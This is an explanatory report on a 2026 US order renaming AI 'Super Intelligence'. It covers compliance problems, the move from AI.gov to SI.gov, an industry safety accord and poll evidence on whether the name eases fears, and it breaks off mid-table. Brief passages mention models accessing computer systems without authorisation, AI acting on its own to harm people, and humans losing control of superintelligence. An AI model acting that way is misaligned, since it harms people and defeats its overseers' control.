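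*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* also covers international standards and companies' compliance programs, the internal rules and checks a firm uses to make sure it obeys the law. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organization, has "artificial intelligence" in its title, and auditors certify companies against it. A certified company would have to explain to a federal customer that its "AI management system" is what the customer's notice calls SI. A similar problem arises with the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide that many companies cite in their policies. The framework can keep its name, but NIST had already announced that it was updating its communications to include the new term.

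Part of the difficulty is that compliance staff track federal notices by keyword, and a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss a notice that uses only "Super Intelligence". A search for "SI" will return many results about the metric system, because SI is its official abbreviation and NIST also publishes guidance on it. Searches can also miss variant spellings, such as the one-word "superintelligence" in the summary printed above Dickey's article, where Dickey uses two words.

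These problems are easy to fix for now. A company can add one line to its policies and contracts saying that "AI" includes anything a federal agency calls SI under the renaming order. That works as long as the order uses the definition in § 9401(3). If a president or Congress defines Super Intelligence separately, the line would be wrong for some systems, and the company would have to go through its documents to find out which. Both lawyers' warnings were forecasts made within three days of the signing, and neither lawyer names a company that had already lost a contract or broken a rule over the wording.

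### America.gov and the industry accord

On the same day, the administration launched America.gov, a federal site where people can ask a chatbot about government services. It is separate from the AI policy site then at AI.gov. Like any chatbot built on a language model, the one on America.gov meets the statutory definition of AI, so the renaming order requires agencies to call it SI in what they publish about it. It is less clear whether the order also covers the chatbot's own replies. They appear on a federal website and the public reads them, which suggests that it does, but no official drafts each one.

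Trump also signed an accord with senior executives of six companies. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, rightly treats it as separate from the order. Trump posted the signed accord on Truth Social that day, and Stanciuc appears to have mistaken its pages for part of the order. Stanciuc lists the signatures of Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

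The accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", makes each company responsible for the safety of its own frontier models. According to Edwards, the companies promised to monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This monitoring concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical threats, and it should also stop models from accessing computer systems without authorisation. A dedicated team inside each company is to confirm that the controls work and that staff correct the faults they find. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same safeguards. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both the internal team and the outside assessor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

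Trump praised the accord as "morally binding", according to Deadline's report of the event, which Political Wire quotes. This means the signers' consciences and reputations hold them to it, and a court could not simply order them to comply. The outside audit is the most substantial promise, since it lets somebody other than the developer look for faults. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and Edwards mentions no duty to publish the reports or send them to the government, so a company could fall short without the public finding out. Vice President JD Vance spoke that day in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord is an example of that approach, since the companies' promises about the safety of their models are voluntary, unlike the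 binding instructions to federal officials about which words to use.

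## The move from AI.gov to SI.gov in October 2026

The renaming order covered websites, so the White House had to change the wording of its own AI policy site, AI.gov. It went further and built a new site, SI.gov. An archived copy shows the new site online on October 13, 2026, two weeks after Trump signed the order.

The code of the site's home page, the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, suggests that the site was then about a day old. The addresses of the images on the page contain long identifiers in a common database format, in which the first eight characters give the time of creation. The identifier for the whole site begins with 6accf825, which is hexadecimal for 1,791,817,765 seconds after the start of 1970, or 11:09 a.m. in Washington on Monday, October 12, a federal holiday. About 40 minutes later, somebody uploaded the picture that appears when people share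 the site on social media. These times show when the builders made the files, not when the public could first see them. But unless an earlier version stood at the same address, SI.gov must have opened on October 12 or 13.

Kratsios announced the site and argued for the new name in a post on X. His office does not seem to have put out a formal statement. The news list on the White House's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* page has nothing between his remarks at a science summit on October 9 and an agreement with Finland on October 29.

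### AI.gov from 2019 to 2025

The first Trump administration launched an AI website on March 19, 2019, according to Federal Times' *How the White House just boosted America's AI focus* (2019), and Route Fifty's *White House launches AI portal* (2019) gives its address as AI.gov. Press accounts of the move to SI.gov instead trace AI.gov to the Biden administration.

The 2019 site was titled "Artificial Intelligence for the American People" and had four themes: American innovation, American industry, the American worker and American values. It described Trump's executive order of February 2019, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and summarized a White House meeting on AI from the year before. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, criticized the site in *White House Launches AI Website, Questions About Public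 Input Remain* (2019) for giving visitors no way to comment on any of this.

Kratsios also presented that site, when he was deputy chief technology officer at OSTP. He told an audience in Washington that it was "a real hub for all the AI projects being done across the agencies", according to *White House Provides Info on Federal AI Projects via New Website* (Edwards, 2019). Seven years later, he introduced its successor, SI.gov.

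The mistake about Biden probably goes back to May 5, 2021, when OSTP released a rebuilt AI.gov. The White House's archived announcement, *The Biden Administration Launches AI.gov* (2021), uses "launches" in its title, but its first sentence refers to "the new AI.gov", which makes sense only if there had been an old one. The rebuilt site belonged to the National AI Initiative Office, which Congress had set up in the same act that contains the statutory definition of AI. The site held strategies, agency news and examples of how the government used AI.

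The 2021 site also had a different tone. EPIC's *White House Launches Website for National AI Initiative, AI.gov* (2021) highlights two of the site's six priorities, "Advancing Trustworthy AI" and "International Cooperation", and notes the site's support for the OECD and G20 AI principles. Neither priority has a counterpart on SI.gov's home page, which presents other countries as competitors in a race or as buyers of American technology.

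Biden's staff rebuilt AI.gov again in 2023 around Executive Order 14110. They used the site to explain the order and recruit AI specialists for federal jobs.

In 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, was preparing a website and programming interface at AI.gov to help agencies use AI. 404 Media's *GitHub is Leaking Trump’s Plans to 'Accelerate' AI Across Government* describes an early version that agency staff had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. It included a tool to show how much each government team was using AI, and the planned launch date was July 4. The agency opened a similar service that August at USAi.gov instead.

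The White House instead used AI.gov to present the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. According to TheWrap's *Trump White House Launches AI Website, Shares Plan for ‘Global Dominance’*, the site set out a plan to win the "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" by cutting regulation, expanding the electric grid and stopping China and other adversaries from "free-riding" on American investment. The site also covered the ethical use of AI at home and abroad.

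Officials replaced the contents of AI.gov in 2021, 2023 and 2025. In October 2026 they moved the site to SI.gov and kept much of its contents.

### Two weeks of changes at the old address

The White House did not immediately apply the order to its own websites. On October 2, the day the Federal Register published the order, AI.gov still had the title "President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan". The site used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence", according to *The government stops saying AI* (2026) by Inside the Suits, a little-known tracker that checks public statements against later documents. The menu on the White House home page had a link called "Lead the World in AI".

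That link was still there on October 5, although an October 4 White House statement on science used the new name seven times and never used "AI." The order set no deadline, so leaving the link up did not violate it.

Staff were preparing to change AI.gov by October 6, the creation date in the identifiers of two "SI GOV" logos, one white and one navy, on the White House site's home page. By October 13, that page was titled *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*. Inside the Suits found the original title in an archived copy from October 8, so the title changed between October 8 and October 13.

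The page archived on October 13 had evidently been only partly updated, with new wording in the headings and main text but not in the names of the programs. Its main heading is "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", the title of the renaming order, and the text below it is about a race for "super intelligence" and the "largest SI ecosystem". The list of programs still includes "AI Education" and the "Presidential AI Challenge". A summary for search engines uses both terms, beginning with "SI initiatives" and ending with "youth education in artificial intelligence".

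The links were also outdated. A button labelled "Read the Executive Order" still led to an address ending in "action-plan". The new page title, "SI Strategy and Action Plan", seems to refer to a document actually titled "America's AI Action Plan". To a reader who did not know the background, the page seemed to describe two technologies, one with a strategy and the other with a school program.

SI.gov was online at the same time, so for at least a day the White House was promoting the same contest for schoolchildren under two names at two web addresses.

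### The text of the two sites

The table compares the two home pages as of October 13. AI.gov had already lost some of its older wording by then, so some differences between SI.gov and the 2025 version of AI.gov were larger than the table shows.

| Part of the page | AI.gov | SI.gov |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan" | "America's Super Intelligence Initiatives" |
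| Headline | "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" | "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." |
| Goal | "Global dominance in super intelligence" | To "lead the world in Super Intelligence" |
| Expected outcome | "Our Nation will win" | The nation "aims to usher in a new golden age" |
| Reward for the winner | "Broad economic and security benefits" | "The economic and security rewards" |
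| School programs | "AI Education", "Presidential AI Challenge" | "SI Education", "Presidential SI Challenge" |
| Companies' pledge | "Pledge to America's Youth" | "Pledge to America's Youth" |
| Executive orders | A button for the renaming order | Summaries of three orders from 2025 |

Most of the argument on SI.gov predates the new name, and the site gives no new reason for racing. Both pages say that whoever has the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards. That sentence is adapted from the AI Action Plan, which said "AI ecosystem" and promised "military" benefits where the pages promise security ones.

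The new version is a little more modest. The home page no longer mentions "global dominance" or flatly predicts that the country will win. These changes in tone aren't evidence of a change in policy. The writers may just have wanted a shorter headline, and the race is still the first thing a visitor reads about.

The largest omission from the SI.gov home page is the Action Plan, for which the White House had rebuilt AI.gov in 2025. The page neither names the plan nor links to it. This makes the site less useful to anyone who wants to know what the government intends to do, though it does not revoke the plan. The 2025 version at least outlined what the administration would do about regulation, electricity and foreign competitors. The new home page covers a few programs and orders, and visitors have to look elsewhere for the strategy connecting them.

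The page also has nothing about testing AI systems for safety or about AI's possible effects on jobs, the two worries Kratsios hoped the name would ease. The closest thing is a passing, unexplained mention of "frontier security in 2026".

Most of what the White House added to SI.gov predates the site. The page now features the Genesis Mission, a federal program to use AI in scientific research, prominently and has short sections on data centers and technology exports. All three initiatives date from 2025. The new page is a better guide to what Trump had ordered so far than the October version of AI.gov, although his orders used the term "artificial intelligence."

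Both pages also quote Trump as saying that the United States "is the Leader in SI". On AI.gov, the quotation adds that "our administration plans to keep it that way". Vice President JD Vance said this sentence about AI in a speech in Paris in February 2025, when no American official was saying "SI". Trump may have repeated it since with the new term. If he did not, the White House has altered a quotation to fit the order, although the order did not require it to.

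### Three orders under new descriptions

The renaming order did not change the titles of earlier executive orders, but the White House described three of them in new words on SI.gov. The table below shows those descriptions beside the originals.

| Order | Original title | Original subject | Description on SI.gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14363, November 24, 2025 | "Launching the Genesis Mission" | An AI platform for science, built on federal data and supercomputers | The "flagship SI-for-Science initiative" |
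| 14318, July 23, 2025 | "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" | Faster permits for very large AI data centers and the equipment they need | Faster permits for "data centers that power Super Intelligence" |
| 14320, July 23, 2025 | "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" | Federal support for companies that sell complete AI packages abroad | "The American SI Stack" |

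The Genesis Mission changed least in substance, but its new description is the easiest to misread. Trump's order told the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' computers with the government's scientific data. Researchers would train models on the data and build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. According to SI.gov, the mission brings together 15 agencies, universities and companies to solve pressing problems "using super intelligence". Under the federal definition, this means using AI, but a reader who took the phrase in its technical sense would imagine a very different and much riskier project.

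The lower-case letters in the description of the Genesis Mission make this misreading more likely, because the phrase seems simply to describe the systems. Elsewhere on the page the White House capitalizes "Super Intelligence", as the order does, which at least helps readers recognize it as an official name.

The new wording about data centers omits a size threshold. Trump's order defined a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, such as training or running models. That is roughly the average consumption of 80,000 American homes. The phrase "data centers that power Super Intelligence" could describe any building with a mail server, since the federal definition of SI covers spam filters. An operator with a 20-megawatt building could conclude from the summary that the order applied to him, and would need the original text to learn that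 it probably did not.

The order's title contains neither "artificial intelligence" nor "AI," so here the White House added the new name to the title rather than replacing the old one.

The export order was meant to *promote* exports, but the White House's summary drops that verb as well as the name. The order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose packages, each combining computer hardware, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications, and then to help the chosen groups with federal financing and diplomacy. In the summary, America "exports its full technology stack" to allies and partners, which presents the sales as taking place. Some may well be, but the order is not evidence of that, and the page gives no figures or names of buyers.

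A foreign ministry that wanted to take part would also have trouble finding the program under this description. The program's official name is the American AI Exports Program, and searching the Federal Register for "American SI Stack" would not lead to the order that created it. The home page gives each order's date but no number, full title or link. The date alone doesn't identify the two listed orders of July 23, 2025, because Trump signed three about AI that day. SI.gov leaves out the third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which concerns political bias in the models that agencies buy.

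A running count of Trump's "executive orders on Super Intelligence" across his two terms appears above the three summaries. A line below the count gives the range as "clearing barriers in January 2025 to frontier security in 2026". The first phrase must refer to "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and the second fits the order on advanced AI that Trump signed in June 2026. But January 2025 is the start of his second term, so the range leaves out the February 2019 order, which the first AI.gov was largely built to publicize.

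Calling any of these "orders on Super Intelligence" is correct under the federal definition but historically misleading, because when Trump signed them he was regulating, funding or promoting something that he and everybody else called AI. The White House had begun to apply the new name retroactively on September 29, in its fact sheet on the renaming order. Inside the Suits noted that the fact sheet refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026 and even to the "SI policies" of the Biden administration, whose officials never used the term. "America's AI Action Plan" keeps its real title in the same document. A historian relying on such summaries could conclude that Biden had a policy on superintelligence, when his main order dealt with AI of many kinds.

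### The old address after the move

AI.gov stayed online, but by October 29 its home page had the same title as SI.gov, "America's Super Intelligence Initiatives", and Inside the Suits could not find "AI" anywhere in the text. The White House may have either redirected visitors to the new address or shown the same page at both.

Keeping the old address is sensible because reports, school websites and news stories have linked to AI.gov since 2019, and those links would fail if the White House dropped it. A stranger was unlikely to take over the name, since only government bodies can register ".gov" addresses. Keeping the address doesn't guarantee that links to particular pages still work. A visitor who follows an old link to the Action Plan and lands on the SI.gov home page will not find the plan mentioned there.

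The main White House site changed in the same weeks. Its menu now had "Lead the World in SI" with a link to SI.gov, though one link called "AI.Gov" was still there on October 29. On SI.gov, the link to the companies' pledge also leads to a White House page with "edai", short for AI education, in its address. Changing a web address breaks every link to it unless somebody sets up a redirect, so an office has a practical reason to keep the old one.

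No program began, ended or received new instructions because of the move. The education task force and the contest for schools both come from Trump's April 2025 order, "Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth". The task force is still meant to bring AI lessons and training to schools and teachers, and the contest, which First Lady Melania Trump promotes, is still open to students and educators. Giella lists a children's competition among the initiatives the White House has launched since the renaming order. If she means the Presidential SI Challenge, that contest was more than a year old and had only changed its name.

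On SI.gov, people can read about policy and sign up for emails. The move did not add a new public service like the chatbot on America.gov. In practice, it mainly affects people who look things up. A teacher searching for the Presidential AI Challenge or a lawyer tracing the export program now needs to know both names.

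## Would a new name ease fears about jobs and safety?

Kratsios promised that the new name would bring a fresh image and calmer feelings about jobs and safety. Polls and experiments can help check this prediction about public opinion.

His prediction depends on an argument with four steps, and he stated only two of them.

| Step in the argument | Did Kratsios state it? |
|---|---|
| Part of people's fear comes from the old name, and in particular from "artificial" | No, but the argument needs it |
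| "Super Intelligence" has better associations | Yes, in effect, when he promised a fresh image |
| The public will adopt the new name | No, but the argument needs it |
| People will then worry less about jobs and safety | Yes, this is the prediction itself |

The prediction that a new name will ease fears depends on two unstated steps, that the old name frightens some people and that people will pay attention to the new one. Even if every step before it is true, the prediction can fail, because a person may like the new name and still fear the technology.

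### Whether the fear comes from the name

Trump's complaint about the word "artificial" does not help Kratsios much. After the White House meeting on September 29, Trump called it "a fake word" and said that it made the technology sound like a hoax, according to *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026). But people who think AI is a hoax have little reason to fear it. A bookkeeper who expects software to take her job believes that the software works. Lawler makes much the same point, writing that most Americans are worried because they agree with Trump that AI is not a hoax.

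A better version of the argument hardly depends on the dictionary meaning of "artificial". People now connect "AI" with fights over data centers, poor career prospects for the young and warnings of catastrophe from industry insiders. Lawler describes the new label as an attempt to evoke the technology's promise without immediately bringing those associations to mind. If the renaming is meant to work this way, almost any new name would do.

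Polls from the weeks around the renaming show a lot of worry, mostly about what the technology does. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), dated September 18, the day before Trump opened his vote on the name, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Many were hopeful about scientific advances but concerned about jobs, and pessimism outweighed optimism overall. They wanted companies to slow development but not stop it.

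*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" in a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, published on October 8. Renaming AI does not slow its development, so it does not address this complaint.

Concern about AI differs widely by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in an Economist/YouGov survey of September 18 to 21. The people Kratsios most needs to reassure are therefore the least likely to accept a new term from Trump.

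In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,446 adults, and 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In June, the Pew Research Center had surveyed 5,023 adults, and 57% rated the risks of AI to society as high. When Pew asked that group to explain why in their own words, the most common answer, from about a quarter of them, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. That worry is about what happens when people hand their thinking to machines, so it doesn't depend on what the machines are called.

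These answers are evidence against Kratsios, but they don't settle the matter. The pollsters asked about "AI" by name, so each answer is a reaction to both the word and the technology. People are also poor judges of what influenced them. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. None of them mentioned its position. A name could also affect people without their noticing, so they wouldn't report it to Pew as a reason for worrying. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change only the name.

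### Experiments that change only the label

A framing effect is what psychologists call a change in people's judgment caused by different wording of the same facts. The standard example comes from a 1981 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Given this wording, 72% chose the certain option. A different group read the same choice described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option when it was worded as 400 people dying.

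Renaming a familiar technology is a much weaker intervention than the change in wording that Tversky and Kahneman tested. Their difference of 50 percentage points shows that wording can matter a great deal, but they got it by switching between gains and losses in a problem that people had never seen before and had no settled view on.

The closest experiment to the one Kratsios needs is in a 2022 paper by Markus Langer and colleagues, "Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!" They asked members of the public about systems that make decisions about people or help others make them, and varied the term for the system, using "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" among others. In the first study, with 397 participants, the term affected what people believed about the system's properties, such as its complexity. In the second, with 622 participants, the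 terms appeared in descriptions of particular uses and affected evaluations such as trust. The researchers concluded that people could use terminology strategically to influence opinion.

That finding supports Kratsios on a point many of his critics would dispute, that names change how people judge a system even when the system is the same, but it supports him on little else. Langer and colleagues did not test the term "super intelligence". They measured reactions to one system doing one job, soon after people had read about it. Someone could trust a program to sort job applications and still expect programs to eliminate jobs.

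Marketing research gives him stronger support. In 2024 Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu published experiments on how the words "artificial intelligence" affect people's willingness to buy. In one, two groups read the same description of a smart television, except that only one version included the term. The group that saw the term was less likely to want the television. The researchers traced the effect to lower emotional trust and found it was larger for products people consider risky, such as medical devices and financial services.

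So the old name does seem to put some people off, at least when they are shopping. However, the researchers compared a description with the term to one without it, so a manufacturer who learns from this will probably advertise a "smart television" and not mention intelligence. They didn't test an "SI-powered television", which might do better than the AI version or considerably worse.

Names also affect which machines come to mind. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave each respondent one of four terms, "artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", and asked which products used it. Of those who got "artificial intelligence", most picked driverless cars and virtual assistants, while well under half picked Google Search or Netflix's recommendations, which also use it. So people's feelings about "AI" were largely feelings about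 its more dramatic examples. A name that made them think of spam filters and film recommendations might well calm them, but "Super Intelligence" seems unlikely to bring those to mind.

The effect of the new name may therefore not be a framing effect. Both names cover the same systems, but a person who has not read the order may not know that. If the new name makes her more worried or more excited, she is responding sensibly to a false belief about what the government means. Her reaction would last only until somebody explained that the term includes the software she already uses.

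### What happened when "global warming" became "climate change"

An earlier American administration tried to calm the public with a milder term. In a 2002 memo, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised politicians to say "climate change", which he considered "less frightening than 'global warming'". He thought it sounded more controllable and lacked the catastrophic connotations of "global warming". President George W. Bush often used "global warming" in speeches in 2001 but had almost stopped by the end of 2002.

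Luntz's reasoning is close to Kratsios's, and researchers later tested it. In a national survey experiment reported in 2011, Ana Villar and Jon Krosnick randomly assigned Americans to rate the seriousness of "global warming", "climate change" or "global climate change". Overall, respondents rated "climate change" and "global warming" as equally serious. Democrats rated "climate change" as less serious, as Luntz would have expected, but Republicans rated it as more serious. In a similar experiment across 31 European countries, they again found no difference overall.

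The label had a clearer effect on whether people believed the problem was real. Also in 2011, Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz published an experiment with 2,267 American adults. Half read that the world's temperature may have been "going up", sometimes called "global warming", and the rest read that it may have been "changing", sometimes called "climate change". The table shows how many in each group thought this was really happening.

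| Group | "Global warming" | "Climate change" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 67.7% | 74.0% | 6.3 points |
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% | 16.2 points |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% | −0.5 points |

A 16-point difference among Republicans is large for a change of a few words. But replacing "warming" with "change" altered the claim as well as the name. A cold winter seems to count against "warming" but is consistent with "change", so a doubter could accept the second claim without changing their views much. Adding "super", by contrast, makes a claim harder to accept. A user whose chatbot has just made a counting mistake will find "artificial intelligence" a fair description but "super" ridiculous.

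The gap between the two climate terms persisted even after people had heard both for years. In 2017 Schuldt and other colleagues reported that about 74% of respondents in a newer national survey believed in "climate change", and about 66% in "global warming". This shows only that the wording of the question still affected the answer, not that people who switched to the milder term became calmer and stayed that way.

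Polling on global warming suggests that public concern can change substantially without a change of name. Gallup used the term "global warming" year after year, yet the share of Americans who worried about it "a great deal" fell from 41% in 2007 to 25% in 2011, then rose to 45% in 2017. Both changes are larger than the effect of the label on the public as a whole.

Experiments on political messages suggest something similar. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2010 that a message's effect tended to fade over days and weeks, and that most people who heard competing messages at different times gave more weight to the latest. The White House can renew whatever effect "Super Intelligence" has by repeating it every day, but it can't prevent a story about layoffs or hacking from being the latest thing people heard.

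### What "super" brings to mind

The new name has the best chance of working as Kratsios hopes among people who don't follow the subject. To them, "super" may be a cheerful everyday word, as in "super idea", and "Super Intelligence" may sound like a more helpful computer. The label experiments don't rule this out.

People who follow AI have already seen the word "superintelligence", mostly in warnings. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it wrote that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, and strong public support. The administration's "super intelligence" sounds the same when spoken, although those warnings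 were about a hypothetical intellect and not about everyday AI such as spam filters.

The warnings continued after Trump signed the order. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A voter who learns the word from SI.gov and then hears Sanders could reasonably ask why the government is promoting something a senator wants to ban.

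Surveys that described AI as surpassing human ability found that most people were wary of it. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 63% of American adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 adults in the fall of 2025, and 64% said that developers should wait until superhuman AI was proven safe and controllable, or never build it. Only 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible without regulation.

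The institute had an interest in that result, and its questions described what the systems could do rather than testing the name alone. In the CBS News poll, Americans wanted to slow the development of "AI" but not stop it, while most of those the institute asked about superhuman AI wanted to hold it back until somebody could show that it was safe. The contrast suggests that the new name could make people more cautious if it leads them to think of today's systems as even slightly closer to superhuman AI.

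Some of the name's defenders describe AI in ways that could add to fears about jobs. Giella quotes Guy Zidkia, the chief executive of a company called mylo AI, who thinks that adopting the term acknowledges the direction of a revolution already under way. Zidkia says this revolution differs from earlier ones because computer code may "replace and eventually surpass" human cognitive abilities as well as physical strength. He means this as praise, but an accountant would find in it the worry about jobs that Kratsios wants to calm, stated more bluntly than most critics of AI would state it.

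Trump overlooks an advantage of the old name. "Artificial" reminds people that somebody made the machine, and perhaps also that it imitates thinking without doing quite the same thing. Both ideas are mildly reassuring, since whoever made a thing can usually change it or switch it off. The speechwriter David Litt argues along similar lines in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (Litt, 2026) that the usual language already puts far too much emphasis on "intelligence" and far too little on "artifice". The new name drops the artifice and strengthens the intelligence, which is the opposite of what would reassure somebody who fears that AI is too capable to control.

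Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 on three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to human existence became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more. A headline conveys far more information than a name, so a name should have a smaller effect. But if "Super Intelligence" has even a weaker version of the same effect, the new name would increase people's fears about safety without easing their fears about jobs.

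A new name may lose its pleasant associations over time. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls this the "euphemism treadmill." People invent a polite word for something they find unpleasant, the word takes on the same unpleasant associations, and they need another one. "Toilet" was once a polite term, but many Americans now say "restroom" to avoid it. On this account, people's feelings come from the thing itself, so renaming it makes it seem more pleasant only for a while.

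The name "SI" was first linked to bad news within seven weeks of the order. On November 13, a reported telecommunications failure stopped flights across the United States, and a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether an AI error might be the cause. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he replied, adding that one could not rule anything out. Hendrix, who recounts the exchange, thinks Mullin almost seemed to be joking. Nobody had established the cause at that point, so viewers who had never heard the new name learned it during a national emergency from an official who could not tell them that the technology was not at fault.

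### Whether the public will adopt it

By the end of November there was little sign that Americans were adopting the name. In a YouGov poll from the week of the signing, 53% of respondents considered "artificial intelligence" the better term for the technology and 9% preferred "super intelligence". Lawler, who reports the figures, gives no sample size, but a 44-point gap is too wide for sampling error to explain in any national poll. The timing is a better reason for caution, since Trump had announced the name only days earlier and people usually prefer the word they know.

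YouGov also asked which term was better, but people can find a term soothing even if they think it is worse. A patient may think "discomfort" is a silly word for pain and still be glad the dentist uses it. The poll is therefore some evidence that people wouldn't adopt the new name, but it doesn't measure how the name would affect those who did.

Two months later, the CNN data analyst Harry Enten compared Google searches for the two names. Over the previous month, "artificial intelligence" had been searched more than the new name in all 50 states, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026). Searches are an imperfect measure of how people talk, because a student looking for a course or a job has to use the words in the listing, whatever she says at home. But curiosity about an unfamiliar term should add some searches, and "super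 intelligence" still did not come first even in states that vote heavily for Trump.

Enten also cited polling that put approval of Trump's handling of AI at 30%, and argued that changing the name would not necessarily improve opinion. The low rating is also a problem for the new name, because Trump has tied it so closely to himself. Giella reports that Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". The choice of term is now partly political, and many people who would have been indifferent to the new one have a reason to avoid it.

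The Affordable Care Act provides a precedent. In September 2013 CNBC asked half of a national sample about the law by that name and the other half about "Obamacare". "Obamacare" had more supporters, 29% against 22%, and also more opponents, 46% against 37%. When the law carried the president's name, people with no opinion of it could base one on what they thought of him. "Super Intelligence" does not contain Trump's name, so the effect should be weaker. But if the new term works in the same way, it will win over some Republicans, who already worry less about AI, and harden the views of some Democrats, who worry more.

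### How much calm a name could bring

The most favorable precedent for Kratsios comes from medicine. Doctors originally called magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) nuclear magnetic resonance. They dropped "nuclear" in the 1980s, partly because they feared that patients would associate it with radiation. The word referred only to the nuclei of atoms in the body, and the scan uses no X-rays or radioactive material. Patients who feared the old name were therefore mistaken, and dropping "nuclear" left them better informed.

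Some fear of AI is surely of this kind. Films have taught people to connect the term with killer robots, and someone who refuses to use a hospital's appointment software because it is "AI" is much like the patient who refused a "nuclear" scan. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu's result with the television suggests that such people exist in measurable numbers. A duller name would help them, but "super intelligence" is not duller than "artificial intelligence". Radiologists replaced a frightening word with a technical one that few patients could picture.

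The larger fears rest on things that people have good reason to believe. AI can do a growing share of paid work, and the people who build it say they might lose control of it. Data centers use a great deal of electricity. Jensen Huang has taken to calling them "super intelligence factories", but the new name won't lower the power bills that lead families to object to one nearby.

For a rough sense of scale, suppose that the new name lowers the share of worried people by six percentage points among those who adopt it, about as much as the climate label moved belief in the whole sample of Schuldt and colleagues. Suppose also that one American in five adopts it, more than twice the share who preferred it in the YouGov poll. The national figure would then fall by 1.2 points. A typical poll of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a change between two such polls has to reach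 about 3.6 points to be distinguishable from chance. Three Americans in five would have to adopt the name to produce a change that large. This assumes that the effect goes in the direction Kratsios wants and doesn't fade.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of his claim, but not his prediction. What people call the technology affects how they judge it, and the term "artificial intelligence" makes some people view it less favorably. The new name probably does nothing to ease fears about jobs, because it changes none of the reasons for them. On safety, it is more likely to frighten than to calm people who know the word's older meaning, though it may please some who don't. The overall effect on safety fears is uncertain because the 2026 polls measured either people's fears or their views of the name, and did not test whether changing the name changed the fears.

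The White House could test this at little cost. A pollster would ask four randomly chosen groups the same questions about jobs and safety, but refer to the technology differently in each. The first group would read "artificial intelligence" and the second "Super Intelligence". The third would read "Super Intelligence, the government's new name for artificial intelligence", which is how most people would encounter the term, and the fourth would read a plain description without a name. The pollster would need about 1,100 people in each group to reliably detect a six-point difference. If only the second group were calmer than the first, the name would be easing fears only because people didn't know it meant artificial intelligence, and the calm would end when they found out. If the fourth group were the calmest, the best advice for Kratsios would be to stop naming the technology and describe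 what each program does.

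## Which companies took up the new name

The renaming order did not require private companies to use the new name, and Trump had told the UN only that he hoped the rest of the world would adopt it. Within a month, several large companies had adopted it in some form. At most of them, only the chief executive's wording changed, but SpaceX and Salesforce renamed products or parts of the business. There is no sign that any company changed its registered legal name.

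| Date in 2026 | Company | What changed | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late September | Nvidia | Jensen Huang's remarks and posts | Executive's words |
| October 4 to 28 | SpaceX | The AI unit's public name, a reporting segment, a partner program | Brand and division names |
| By October 7 | Project Prometheus | Jeff Bezos's remarks in an interview | Executive's words |
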